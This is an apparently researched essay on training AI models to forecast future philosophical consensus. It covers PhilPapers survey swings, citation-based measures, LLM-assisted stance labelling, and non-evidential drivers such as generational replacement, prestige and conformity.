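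Only 3.8% of the philosophers surveyed agreed with Dietrich that there is no philosophical progress, while 46.6% said there is a little and 41.7% said there is a lot. However, philosophers have an obvious interest in believing that their field makes progress.

### Progress without agreement

Agreement may be the wrong thing to look for. In *Would Disagreement Undermine Progress?*, Dellsén, Lawler and Norton argue that a field can make progress on a question while its experts disagree widely, and even while their disagreement grows. Suppose a field made progress only when at least 80% of its experts came to accept an answer. Then a rise in acceptance from 75% to 85% would count as progress but a rise from 65% to 75% would not, which would be strange. Progress could also increase disagreement, as when a few people discover that a unanimous view is mistaken.

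This is persuasive about progress, but it doesn't help much with training. Dellsén and colleagues accept that disagreement can leave us unable to tell which developments are progress, and a developer can't reward progress that nobody can identify. Their example does suggest that it would be better to ask the model to predict the percentage who will hold a view than whether the view will pass some threshold. A move from 65% to 75% would then count as much as a move from 75% to 85%.

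Helton (2022), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, suggests that broad agreement may even be a bad sign. Helton imagines two long-lived communities of philosophers, one that mostly agrees on the central questions and one that never does for long. The agreeing community seems defective, like a group organised around a doctrine. Helton concludes that either such agreement is a symptom of some defect, or our present methods are hopelessly inadequate for philosophy. Helton admits that not everyone shares the intuition, but dogmatism and good argument can still produce the same survey result.

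### What a consensus is worth as evidence

The philosophers who ran the 2020 survey considered whether its results might be a guide to the truth but did not claim that they were, writing that "it is not clear whether philosophy tends to converge to the truth". The calculation in the previous section showed why this matters, but it left out the possibility that philosophers never agree.

Suppose a view has a 0.5 probability of being true. Philosophers will reach a consensus in its favour with probability 0.4 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. If they do reach that consensus, the probability that the view is true becomes

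(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.2 / 0.3 ≈ 0.67

Only the ratio of 0.4 to 0.2 matters here. If consensus were ten times rarer, with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.02, reaching it would still raise the view's probability to 0.67. If the two probabilities were equal, consensus would leave the view's probability unchanged, however many philosophers agreed.

Now suppose there are 100 such questions and the same figures apply to a consensus against a view, so that philosophers settle on the right answer 40% of the time, the wrong one 20% of the time, and neither 40% of the time:

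| | Consensus for the view | Consensus against it | No consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| View is true (50 questions) | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| View is false (50 questions) | 10 | 20 | 20 |

A model that predicted every consensus correctly and reported each one as true would be wrong on 20 of the 60 settled questions. More training on opinion could not correct those errors, because the reward function would score them as correct.

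*Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress* (Smith, 2024) argues that for many philosophical questions, agreement gives us no reason to believe the agreed answer. The argument starts from Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about voting. If 101 people judge a question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each has a 40% chance. So whether agreement among philosophers supports an answer depends on whether the average philosopher has a better than 50% chance of being right.

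Smith doubts that we have good reason to think so, because people tend to judge evidence by what they already believe. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies about whether it deters murder, and each side found the study that supported its view more convincing. If philosophers reason like this, the majority's reliability will depend on how many of them started out with the right view, and we can't check that without already knowing which view is right.

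This shows that we don't know the ratio, not that it is 1, but ignorance can have the same effect. Someone who thinks the probabilities are equally likely to be 0.4 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.4 should average them to 0.3 each, and so should learn nothing from a consensus. Someone who is 75% confident in the favourable version gets averages of 0.35 and 0.25, and a consensus then raises the probability of the view to about 0.58. The case for a future-consensus target therefore needs a reason to think that arguments move philosophers in the right direction, and that reason is likely to be stronger for some kinds of question than for others.

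### Which questions suit the method

The easiest questions to use are about whether a particular argument or theory fails. Chalmers once asked philosophers on the internet for arguments that nearly everyone accepts, and most of the suggestions were arguments against fairly specific views. One was the perfect actor argument against logical behaviourism, the theory that being in pain is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. An actor could have all the right dispositions and feel nothing. A model can find a counterexample like this by thinking about the theory, which is the skill the developer wants to reward. However, most philosophical arguments fail to convince most philosophers, so a model that always predicts failure would do well unless the developer also includes arguments that survived.

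Conditional claims are also promising, because opponents can agree on them. For example, philosophers use "zombies" to mean imaginary beings physically identical to us but without consciousness. Many people who think consciousness is physical, and many who don't, accept that if zombies are possible, then consciousness isn't physical. They disagree about whether zombies are possible. But surveys rarely include conditionals, so the developer would have to infer philosophers' opinions from their writing.

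Technical results produce the firmest agreement. David Lewis proved in 1976 that the probability of "if A then C" can't in general be the probability of C given A. Suppose the two were always equal, including after we learn something new:

1. If we learn that C is true, the probability of C given A becomes 1, so the probability of "if A then C" is 1 too.
2. If we learn that C is false, both become 0.
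3. So before we learn anything, the probability of "if A then C" is just the probability that C is true.
4. But then the probability of C given A equals the probability of C, whatever A and C are.

That is absurd, because the probability that a die shows six is 1/6, but 1/3 given that the number is even. A philosopher can still avoid this conclusion by denying that "if A then C" means the same thing before and after we learn something. Few questions in philosophy are this clear-cut, and when one is, a developer could reward the model for a correct proof instead of waiting for a consensus.

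Applied moral questions look attractive because the 2020 figures show more agreement about abortion and capital punishment than about any theory of ethics, and because they are among the questions on which people most want help. But Smith identifies concrete and applied questions as ones where people have strong convictions before they study any philosophy. Chalmers likewise suggests that philosophers' agreement on whether all people are equal reflects a wider change in society. A model could forecast such a change from politics alone. Smith expects less bias on abstract and narrow questions, though where philosophers studied may still influence their answers. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that most of his contemporaries at Oxford accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while most of those who had studied at Harvard did not.

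Perennial disputes, such as free will and the foundations of ethics, are the worst suited. They rarely settle, so the record contains few outcomes, and a model gets most of its reward by predicting that little will change. But they are also the questions for which a substitute answer key would be most valuable. A developer can train on refutations and conditionals and hope that the skill carries over to these disputes, but Chalmers's point about deniable premises is a reason for doubt, since philosophers have accumulated small results for a century without agreeing on the big answers.

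Philosophy has plenty of small questions to choose from. LSE's *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), which announces a paper by Lewis Ross, describes a discipline that breaks its big questions into ever smaller ones and publishes thousands of works on them, while its members remain notoriously reluctant to defer to each other. A narrow claim may therefore be undisputed only because nobody has read it, so the developer should prefer claims that a reasonable number of specialists have discussed.

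### Keeping the questions that never settled

A developer who looks through the history of philosophy for clear outcomes will naturally keep the questions that have them. This seems harmless but can ruin the training. Suppose that philosophers in 1926 were debating 100 questions and had settled 20 of them by 2026. The developer asks how likely each question is to settle by then, and compares two models that know nothing about the individual questions. These are their Brier scores, where lower is better:

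| Forecast given for every question | Score on the 20 settled questions | Score on all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

On the 20 settled questions alone, a model that always predicts that a dispute will end scores perfectly, far better than a well-calibrated model. Training on only those questions would teach a model to predict with certainty that today's disputes will end too.

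The opposite mistake is to start from the questions that are famous now. Questions are famous partly because philosophers disagree about them, so this list will leave out most of what philosophers have settled. Chalmers avoids this problem by measuring convergence on the questions that were big at the start of the period, and a developer can do the same. For a test that begins in 1926, the developer could decide to take questions from every tenth article in that year's journals before anyone looks up what happened next, and keep the questions that never settled.

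Philosophers will have reached consensus on some questions and later lost it. Arthur Lovejoy complained to the American Philosophical Association in 1916 that one generation's fashion becomes the next generation's error and then returns to favour in the third. Recording opinion on each question at several dates would keep a view that was widely accepted in 1950 but not in 1990 from being labelled in the training data as a permanent consensus.

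## Measuring philosophical opinion and how it moves

Once the developer has a list of questions, they have to find out what philosophers came to think about each one. Surveys give the most direct evidence, but the first large one dates from 2009. For earlier years, such as 1965, the developer has to infer philosophers' opinions from their publications.

### Two surveys, eleven years apart

Bourget and Chalmers ran the first PhilPapers Survey in late 2009 and described it in *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2013). They invited all 1,972 regular faculty members at 99 leading philosophy departments (80 of them in the US or UK), and 931 completed the survey. It had 30 multiple-choice questions, such as "Free will: compatibilism, libertarianism, or no free will?" Respondents could accept an answer, lean toward it, or choose another response, such as that the question was too unclear to answer.

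The 2020 survey went to 7,685 philosophers, from many more departments and countries than the original survey, and 1,785 completed it. Everyone received the same 40 questions, including the original 30, and another ten drawn at random from a separate set of 60. They could also volunteer to answer the remaining 50.

Subtracting the 2009 percentages from the 2020 ones can give the wrong measure of how opinion changed. In 2009, 51.6% of respondents favoured classical logic, the standard system in which every statement is either true or false. The headline figure for 2020 is 53.6%, which looks like a small gain. However, the 2020 figure covers a wider group of philosophers, includes people who chose more than one answer, and leaves out people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue.

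To compare 2020 fairly with 2009, Bourget and Chalmers looked at only 100 departments in 2020, which they chose in much the same way as in 2009. They counted only people who endorsed a single answer, and included those who skipped the question in the total. On this basis, support for classical logic fell from 51.6% to 39.8%.

### How to measure a swing

Non-classical logic gained little of that lost support, rising only from 15.4% to 17.0%, while the share who gave some other response or none rose by ten points. The survey's main measure of change is therefore the swing, which is the change in a position's share of opinion relative to its rivals.

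The first step is to calculate each position's relative strength, which is its share minus the average share of all the positions on offer. If 50% of respondents endorse one view and 30% endorse the other, the average is 40%, so their relative strengths are +10 and −10. The swing is the relative strength in 2020 minus the relative strength in 2009. For non-classical logic:

- In 2009 the average share was (51.6 + 15.4)/2 = 33.5, so its relative strength was 15.4 − 33.5 = −18.1.
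- In 2020 the average share was (39.8 + 17.0)/2 = 28.4, so its relative strength was 17.0 − 28.4 = −11.4.
- The swing was −11.4 − (−18.1) = +6.7.

These were some of the largest swings in the comparable departments:

| Position | Share in 2009 | Share in 2020 | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariantism (the standard for "knowing" something is the same in every conversation) | 31.1% | 21.0% | −7.5 |
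| Non-classical logic | 15.4% | 17.0% | +6.7 |
| Contextualism (the standard for "knowing" something varies between conversations) | 40.1% | 42.4% | +5.1 |
| Externalism about moral motivation (people can judge an act right without being at all motivated to do it) | 29.8% | 33.2% | +4.4 |
| A priori knowledge exists | 71.1% | 74.8% | +4.3 |
| Humean view of laws (laws of nature only summarise what happens) | 24.7% | 24.4% | +4.3 |

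The last row shows why a forecasting question has to specify the measure. The Humean view's share fell slightly, but its swing was positive because its rival lost almost nine points. A model that predicted in 2009 that Humeanism would gain ground would be right only if the prediction were scored on swing rather than share.

If we treat the respondents as random samples, the swing on logic has a margin of error of roughly 3 or 4 points. The largest swings are therefore probably real, but chance could explain many of the smaller ones. The two surveys have only 30 questions in common, so they give a developer very few clear swings to test a forecaster on.

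Among people who answered both surveys, most swings were under 2 points. Bourget and Chalmers take this as support for the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views. But changes in opposite directions cancel out, so a small swing is compatible with a lot of individual movement. Swings in this group sometimes differed from those in the rest of their departments, which matters for estimating how much of a shift was due to arguments.

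### Where survey labels go wrong

Most of the philosophers invited to take the survey in 2020 didn't complete it. Among those who did, specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were about one and a half times as common as in the target group, and women were underrepresented. Giving more weight to underrepresented groups changed few results by more than 3 percentage points, but it cut the share who think true contradictions are impossible from 54% to 45%. Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as how much people dislike multiple-choice questions about philosophy.

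Volunteers also biased the results on the 60 additional questions. Among philosophers assigned the question about immortality, 37% would choose to live forever. The figure rises to 43% when those who volunteered to answer it are included.

The questionnaire can also change the answers. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge. Among philosophers in 2020 who would not push the man, 32.9% also said not to switch the trolley if they saw the footbridge case first, compared with 16.5% if they saw it second. The 2009 survey had no footbridge case, so the 3.1-point swing against switching since 2009 may come at least partly from the new question. If so, a forecaster who predicted no change would lose points unfairly.

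Many philosophers also disliked having to choose between the answers on offer. Bourget and Chalmers, in *Editors' thoughts*, accept that the options were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive. Respondents in 2020 could endorse a combination of answers or write in their own, but not everyone noticed. Allowing combinations matters most where views overlap. In 2020, 37% of respondents supported virtue ethics, but only 25% chose it alone.

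Both surveys lean toward analytic philosophy, the dominant tradition in English-speaking universities. In 2020, 1,430 of the 1,785 respondents described themselves as analytic and 113 as continental. Outside six mainly English-speaking countries, the survey covered only philosophers who publish in English. A model trained to predict these results would mainly learn to predict the views of analytic philosophers, which may differ from those of other philosophers.

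Specialists sometimes answer very differently from other philosophers. Among respondents in 2020 who chose a side, 78% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. This is a problem even for a developer who wants the opinion of the whole profession, because the mix of specialists can change between surveys. If philosophers of religion went from 5% to 10% of respondents, the overall share of theists would rise by about 3 percentage points without anyone changing their mind.

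### Citations measure attention

For earlier periods, the developer can count how often philosophers wrote about a view or cited its defenders. These counts are easy to get for a whole century, but they measure attention, and philosophers give a lot of attention to views they reject.

For *The 376 Most-Cited Contemporary Authors in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Schwitzgebel (2024) searched about 208,000 bibliography entries and counted each author once per encyclopedia article. David Lewis came first by a wide margin, cited in 307 articles. One of Lewis's best-known views is that other possible worlds are concrete places as real as our own, but only 4.6% of respondents in the 2020 survey accepted or leaned toward the view that possible worlds are concrete. An estimate of support for this view based on Lewis's citations would therefore be far too high.

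Topic counts have the same problem. The philosopher Brian Weatherson used a topic model to sort 32,261 articles from twelve journals into 90 topics. A topic model is a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same articles. *2.15 Verification*, a chapter of an online history of the journals, describes a topic of 403 articles that centres on the positivists' criterion of meaning. Another chapter, *4.5 Logic and Mathematics*, reports that this topic peaked in 1950 at 4.5% of all articles, compared with 1.5% in an average year. Many of the articles were about the criterion's problems, including a 1951 paper called "Amending the Verification Principle", so the peak doesn't show that positivism was at its most popular in 1950. Weatherson thinks that verification became a topic in its own right because philosophers were starting to doubt that any version of the criterion was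 defensible.

The program also uses only words, not their meanings. In *1.9 Strengths and Weaknesses*, Weatherson warns that it can't distinguish a change of topic from a change of style, such as the fashion for short, plain words in midcentury Britain.

Attention can also come long after an argument first appears. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Discussion Arcs for Topics and Philosophers*, tracked how often certain terms appear in the titles, abstracts and keywords of philosophy articles. In 1975, Hilary Putnam published the "Twin Earth" thought experiment, which imagines a planet just like ours except that what people there call "water" is a different chemical. Discussion of it peaked in the 1990s. A developer who measured discussion of it in 1980 might have concluded that the argument had failed.

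Citations to most articles then fade within a decade or so. *A Break in the Citation Patterns* (Weatherson 2024) takes articles published in 1984–1988 and compares the 15 most cited by 1993 with the 15 most cited in 2018–2022. Only three articles appear on both lists, whereas five to seven is common for other periods. A decline in citations is hard to interpret, because philosophers may stop citing a claim when they reject it, when they lose interest in it, or when everyone takes it for granted.

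The obvious remedy is to read what philosophers say about the works they cite. Petrovich (2018), in *Accumulation of Knowledge in Para-Scientific Areas. The Case of Analytic Philosophy*, did this for 60 highly cited articles, ten from each decade from the 1950s to the 2000s. Of their 1,293 references, 37.9% supported the author's argument, 23.1% were critical, and 21.4% gave neutral background. The critical share fell from 30.7% in the 1950s to 10.4% in the 2000s, but the supporting share didn't rise to match, and most of the growth was in neutral background. Petrovich concludes that the literature accumulated without a growing consensus.

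### Asking language models what a paper accepts

Petrovich's method is too slow for several hundred questions, so a developer would probably want language models to do most of the reading. *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu, 2026) tested this on a fairly philosophical dispute. Some cognitive scientists model the mind as weighing evidence according to the rules of probability. Realists think the brain works this way, while instrumentalists regard the models as useful mathematical tools. Authors often don't say which view they hold.

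An expert wrote detailed rules for scoring passages on a scale from instrumentalist to realist, and scored 251 passages as a reference. Three language models from different companies then used one set of instructions to score 6,858 passages from 210 articles. Their scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The models agreed more closely about which articles were more realist, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.97. But for passages in the middle of the scale, where authors hedge, alpha fell to 0.16.

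The early instructions told the language models which score to treat as the default and roughly how common each score should be. This made agreement look better because the instructions partly gave away the expected result. Anyone labelling historical opinion could easily make the same mistake. For example, if a developer's instructions mentioned that positivism was in decline by 1965, the models might label ambiguous papers as evidence of that decline.

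Agreement between language models is also weaker evidence than agreement between people who trained separately, because the models may share biases from similar training data, as Kucuk and colleagues acknowledge. Their study had only one human expert, so it couldn't show how often two humans would have agreed.

Even a correct reading of one paper is weak evidence of what a whole field believes. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026), language models judged scientific claims using a single abstract that experts had chosen as a reference, and their verdicts matched the consensus only 60.3% of the time. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) describes a system that combined many papers on high-temperature superconductivity and recovered how beliefs in the field changed over time. But the system could not tell whether a citation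 was supportive or critical, which is a serious gap for using it on philosophy.

### Labelling one question

Suppose the developer wants to know whether most philosophers had given up logical positivism by 1965. One reasonable procedure would be:

1. Replace the name of the movement with a specific claim, since people can accept part of a movement. Here the claim could be the positivists' criterion of meaning.
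2. Choose the journals and years before reading anything, say 1961 to 1965. Take the articles that contain words such as "verifiable" or "meaningless", and add a random sample of the others to catch authors who discuss the claim in different words. Count each author once, so that one prolific critic doesn't dominate.
3. Write rules for labelling each author as accepting the claim, rejecting it, or neither, with examples of each. Remove names and dates from the articles where possible.
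4. Have two philosophers label the same 100 authors independently, and calculate their agreement.
5. If they agree well enough, have language models label the remaining authors, and check them against human labels that they have not seen.

For the third step, *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) has useful rules for classifying court opinions. Raters should rate only the reasoning in the text and ignore the judge's reputation. They should choose the neutral option only if the text has no relevant evidence, the evidence is balanced, or they can't reasonably infer a tendency. This limit on neutral ratings may be too strict for philosophy, because judges have to decide cases, while philosophers often discuss a claim without taking a side.

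As an example of the fourth step, suppose the two philosophers disagree about 15 of the 100 authors. Across both sets of labels, 60% are "rejects", 15% are "accepts" and 25% are "neither". Two labels drawn at random would differ with probability 1 − (0.6² + 0.15² + 0.25²) = 0.555, so alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.555, or about 0.73. By a common rule of thumb, alpha should be at least 0.8, but values above about 0.67 allow tentative conclusions.

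The raw agreement of 85% is not a reliable measure, because raters could agree almost as often by chance. Two raters who labelled authors at random, choosing "rejects" 90% of the time and "accepts" the rest, would agree 82% of the time.

Suppose the philosophers resolve their disagreements and count 60 authors who reject the claim, 15 who accept it and 25 who do neither. Then between 60% and 85% of the authors reject it, depending on what the other 25 privately believe. Most have given it up either way, so the outcome is 1. If the question had been whether three-quarters had given it up, the answer would depend on those 25 authors. The developer should score forecasts on such questions under both possible outcomes and see whether the ranking of the forecasters changes. Dropping the questions would make the remaining set unusually clear-cut.

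The developer can also test the procedure on years for which surveys exist. If it is applied to articles from just before 2009 and just before 2020, it should give roughly the same swings as the PhilPapers surveys. Authors who publish on a question are mostly specialists, so the fairest comparison is with the specialists' answers. If the procedure showed contextualism losing ground among specialists when the surveys showed it gaining, the developer would have little reason to trust the procedure's labels for 1965.

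## Finding out how much of a shift was due to arguments

The developer may have accurate labels showing that most philosophers had given up the positivists' criterion of meaning by 1965, without knowing why they did. Some philosophers may have read a good objection and changed their minds, while others may have retired and their departments may have hired people who never held the view. Retirement, hiring and prestige are non-evidential drivers, meaning causes of opinion change other than arguments or evidence. If they explain most of the shifts in a backtest, a good score is weak evidence that the model can judge arguments.

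### Do theories win because their opponents die?

The physicist Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents "eventually die" and a new generation grows up familiar with it, not because the opponents are convinced. This is now called Planck's principle. If it held in philosophy, a good forecaster could predict changes in consensus mostly from philosophers' ages.

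The evidence that older scientists resist new theories is fairly weak. The best-known test is *Planck's Principle* (1978), by Hull, Tessner and Diamond, which examined the reception of Darwin. According to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, the researchers tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 and found that age had no influence on whether they accepted evolution. It is probably safer to say that age had a small influence. In geology, older scientists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones, perhaps because being wrong is less risky for someone with a secure job.

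Younger researchers do seem more willing to try new ideas. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, which used the text of nearly all biomedical articles since 1946, reports that younger researchers' papers are more likely to build on new ideas. Papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author were the most likely to do so. But researchers can try out an idea without accepting it, and the result for mixed teams doesn't fit a simple divide between young and old.

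Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, examined whether a field changes after its leading figure dies. They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61, while still doing research. They identified 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, using a program that groups articles by subject rather than by citations. Because subfields tend to grow and then shrink anyway, they also found 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive, and compared how the number of articles changed in the two groups after the death.

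Relative to the comparison subfields, the number of articles by the dead star's former co-authors fell by 20.7%, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. That rise was largest, at about 38%, for articles that ended up in the most-cited 1%, and there was no rise in the least-cited quarter.

This supports only part of what Planck said. Most of the extra articles came from scientists who had worked in other fields, few of whom were new to science. The stars don't seem to have kept them out deliberately, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a grant panel, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure.

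We should be careful about applying this to philosophy. The study counted articles, not beliefs, and the newcomers generally did not overturn earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against extending the findings to fields that organise research differently, and philosophers mostly write alone.

### A generational forecast for philosophy

The two PhilPapers surveys let us test a generational forecast on philosophers. In the 2009 data, Bourget and Chalmers found five views that were noticeably more popular among younger respondents:

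- the Humean view of laws of nature
- externalism about mental content, which says that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings
- the B-theory of time, on which no moment is objectively the present
- the view that a person would survive a teletransporter that rebuilt their body from new matter
- invariantism about knowledge claims

The correlations with year of birth ranged from 0.12 to 0.146, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Bourget and Chalmers caution that researchers often regard correlations this small as too weak to reveal any underlying mechanism. Small differences between generations could still add up over time if younger philosophers keep their views as they replace older ones.

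We can estimate by how much. For the Humean view, the calculation goes roughly like this:

1. In 2009 the respondents' birth years had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 12 years. If the mix of ages stayed the same, the average birth year would be 11 years later by 2020, which is about 0.92 standard deviations.
2. With a correlation of 0.146, we would expect opinion to move by 0.146 × 0.92 ≈ 0.13 standard deviations.
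3. Count each Humean as +1, each opponent as −1 and everyone else as 0. The standard deviation of opinion is then about 0.84, so the average should rise by 0.13 × 0.84 ≈ 0.11. In other words, the gap between the two shares should move 11 points in the Humeans' favour.
4. When a question has two positions, the swing is half the change in this gap, or about 5.5 points.

Similar arithmetic gives a swing of roughly 4 to 6 points towards each of the five views. The next table shows the actual swings in comparable departments and among the people who answered both surveys.

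| View that younger philosophers favoured in 2009 | Correlation with year of birth | Swing in comparable departments | Swing among the same people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humean view of laws | 0.146 | +4.3 | +1.9 |
| Externalism about mental content | 0.145 | +0.4 | −2.2 |
| B-theory of time | 0.143 | +1.8 | −1.8 |
| Surviving the teletransporter | 0.136 | −1.7 | −2.2 |
| Invariantism | 0.12 | −7.5 | −5.4 |

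The forecast got the direction right for three of the five views, and only the Humean view shifted by close to the predicted amount. Invariantism fell more than any other position in the survey. On average, the five views lost about half a point. Someone who predicted in 2009 that the profession would move toward the views of younger philosophers would have done slightly worse than someone who predicted no change.

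The forecast for invariantism would still have been wrong if it had deferred to specialists. Among respondents in 2009 who chose a side, 61% of specialists in epistemology and the philosophy of language were invariantists, compared with 33% of other philosophers. Invariantism lost more support than any other view, even though both the young and the experts had favored it.

On four of the five questions, people who answered both surveys moved away from the view that the young had favoured (last column). One reason for the failure may be that some views appeal to philosophers early in their careers and lose their appeal later. Each generation would then start out with these views and drop them, and the profession as a whole needn't change. We can't distinguish this from a lasting difference between generations using a single survey. Most of the differences in the table are also small enough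 to be due to chance.

### Who changed their mind and who was new

On four of the five questions, the departments moved further towards the younger philosophers' view than individual philosophers tracked over time did. The replacement of older philosophers by younger ones therefore seems to have shifted opinion roughly as forecast, while philosophers who changed their minds shifted it back.

For a cleaner comparison in 2020, Bourget and Chalmers calculated "institutional" swings for departments, excluding everyone who had answered both surveys, and "personal" swings for the people they had excluded. The two sometimes went in opposite directions. Departments swung towards a priori knowledge while individuals swung away from it, and the reverse happened for naturalism about philosophical method. Views that did better in departments than among individuals tended to be more popular with younger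 philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers concluded that much, but not all, of the difference came from younger faculty who had not taken the 2009 survey.

Here are the largest swings from the previous section, split in the same rough way as before:

| Position | Swing in comparable departments | Swing among the same people |
|---|---|---|
| Invariantism | −7.5 | −5.4 |
| Non-classical logic | +6.7 | +4.8 |
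| Externalism about moral motivation | +4.4 | 0.0 |
| A priori knowledge exists | +4.3 | −1.5 |

For a developer, the top two rows are encouraging, since the biggest changes also appear among people who answered both surveys. Those people did not shift toward externalism about moral motivation, however, so its gain seems to have come from changes in who was in the departments or who chose to respond.

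But even when the same people change their answers, arguments may not be the reason. The largest such shift, 5.9 points against switching in the trolley problem, may be partly due to the new footbridge question. People can also change their minds because their colleagues did.

### Why replacement can carry evidence

When younger philosophers replace older ones, the resulting shift in opinion can still be partly due to arguments. A philosopher who has defended a theory for thirty years has a reputation to protect and may be skilled at answering objections. A graduate student can read the theory, the objections and the replies with much less at stake. If students keep reading the same exchange and siding with the critics, that is some evidence that the critics are right, even if nobody in the older generation concedes. The rise in highly cited work after a star scientist's death also suggests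 that newcomers can contribute something valuable, although citations don't show that the newcomers were right.

How strong this evidence is depends on how students choose between theories. They have less of a stake in the old theory, but they need a supervisor and a job, which gives them a reason to prefer a popular one. Students who find a subject's leading theories absurd may never enter it. Many also learn the arguments from a teacher who has already taken a side, which is one explanation for G. A. Cohen's observation about Oxford and Harvard. The evidence is strongest when students adopt a view that their own teachers reject and that won't help them get hired.

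### Prestige and hiring

Philosophy departments hire more from some doctoral programs than from others. Wapman and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention*, found that about 20% of American universities had trained 80% of the professors with American doctorates in all fields combined. Carolyn Dicey Jennings and colleagues have collected data on where each philosophy department's graduates find work.

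Hiring can shift opinion among philosophers even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 60% of philosophers who trained at a few famous departments accept a view, compared with 40% of everyone else. If graduates of those departments make up 20% of the profession, the view has 44% support. If their share grows to 40%, support rises to 48%. That 4-point gain is about the size of most of the largest shifts in opinion between 2009 and 2020.

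It is unclear whether real differences are this large. In the 2009 survey, philosophical views correlated about as strongly with having an American doctorate as with year of birth, with average correlations of 0.091 and 0.089 across all the answers. Both correlations are weak, but region is a crude measure of where somebody studied.

Helen De Cruz (2018) argues in *Prestige Bias* that philosophers' reliance on prestige filters out women, people of colour and people from poorer backgrounds, and distorts judgments of philosophical quality. The distortion would be the more serious problem for a future-consensus target. If philosophers think an argument is better because its author works at a famous department, even a sincere change of mind can be partly due to the author's affiliation.

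An experiment in finance provides good evidence that names matter in this way. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked reviewers to judge a paper written jointly by a Nobel laureate and a little-known research associate, and varied which name the reviewers saw. More than 20% recommended accepting it when they saw the laureate's name, but less than 2% did when they saw the associate's. It may be reasonable to trust a laureate more on data that reviewers can't check, but that reason is much weaker in philosophy, where the whole argument is usually in the paper.

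Shared training also makes a consensus less informative than its size suggests. If each pair of n people's opinions has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent opinions. With 100 philosophers and a correlation of 0.1, that is about nine independent opinions. Counting more graduates of the same few departments would hardly help, because the figure can't exceed ten at that correlation.

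### Journals and the limits of attention

Editors can change what a field seems to believe much faster than retirement can. Katzav and Vaesen (2017), in *On the emergence of American analytic philosophy*, examined the contents and changing editors of *The Philosophical Review*. They argue that analytic philosophy developed alongside many other approaches in America and came to dominate partly because the journal's editors promoted it. In *Analytic philosophy, 1925–69*, Katzav (2018) describes a similar change at *The Journal of Philosophy*, which in the first half of the 1960s went from publishing work from many traditions to publishing almost only analytic work.

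The speed of the change makes this explanation plausible, because a whole profession is unlikely to have changed its mind in five years. But it doesn't show that editors were the only cause. Philosophers may already have been moving towards analytic philosophy, which may be why analytic philosophers became editors. Politics is another possible cause, and it comes up again in explanations of the decline of positivism. A developer who uses journal articles to label philosophical opinion could mistake the effect of a new editor for a change in philosophers' views. Including journals with different editors, as well as books, would reduce this risk.

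Randall Collins proposed a more general limit in *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998), a history of philosophers' networks from ancient China and Greece to the 20th century. According to his "law of small numbers", a philosophical community can pay attention to only about three to six rival schools at once. When there are more, some lose their followers or merge. When one school dominates, it tends to split, because its members need something to disagree about.

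If Collins is right, a school can disappear because the field was crowded, and a winning school can break up without anyone refuting it. But he had to work from the philosophers whom later generations remembered. Historians have limited attention too, so the small number of schools he found may partly reflect how many they wrote about.

### Going along with colleagues

Conformity affects people who stay in the profession, so it can look exactly like persuasion. Weatherall and O'Connor modelled its effects mathematically in *Conformity in scientific networks*. Each simulated researcher repeatedly chooses between two actions, such as prescribing one of two drugs, without knowing which works better. Researchers see their own results and those of their neighbours in a network, and revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. They also prefer to do what their neighbours do.

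For example, suppose a doctor thinks a new drug cures 55% of patients and the old one cures 50%. The doctor's four colleagues all prescribe the old drug, and the doctor values matching each of them as much as raising the cure rate by 2 percentage points. Matching all four is then worth 8 points, which is more than the new drug's 5-point advantage, so the doctor prescribes the old drug. If the others reason the same way, nobody tries the new drug or learns more about it.

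Weatherall and O'Connor found that conformity generally makes a community worse at reaching an accurate consensus and can leave it permanently divided. The outcome depends on who is connected to whom. Philosophy differs from drug trials, and a simulation can't measure how strongly real philosophers want to agree with each other. But the doctor example shows that people's public actions can differ from their beliefs.

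Philosophers are susceptible to this because they often misjudge what their colleagues think. In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers to predict the survey's results, and the predictions were often quite inaccurate. Bourget and Chalmers imagine an author who accepts the analytic–synthetic distinction but leaves it out of an article because she thinks most philosophers reject it. In fact, 65% of respondents accepted it. An anonymous survey would record her opinion, which a count of articles would miss.

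### Checks an evaluator can run

A simple way to check whether a forecasting model relies more on arguments or on social information is to test three copies of it. The first gets only the arguments, with names, universities and journal titles removed. The second gets only social information, such as authors' ages, where they trained, who supervised them and how often others cite them. The third gets everything. If their Brier scores are 0.17, 0.22 and 0.16, where lower is better, the model is getting most of its accuracy from the arguments. If the first two scores were swapped, most of its accuracy would be coming from the social information.

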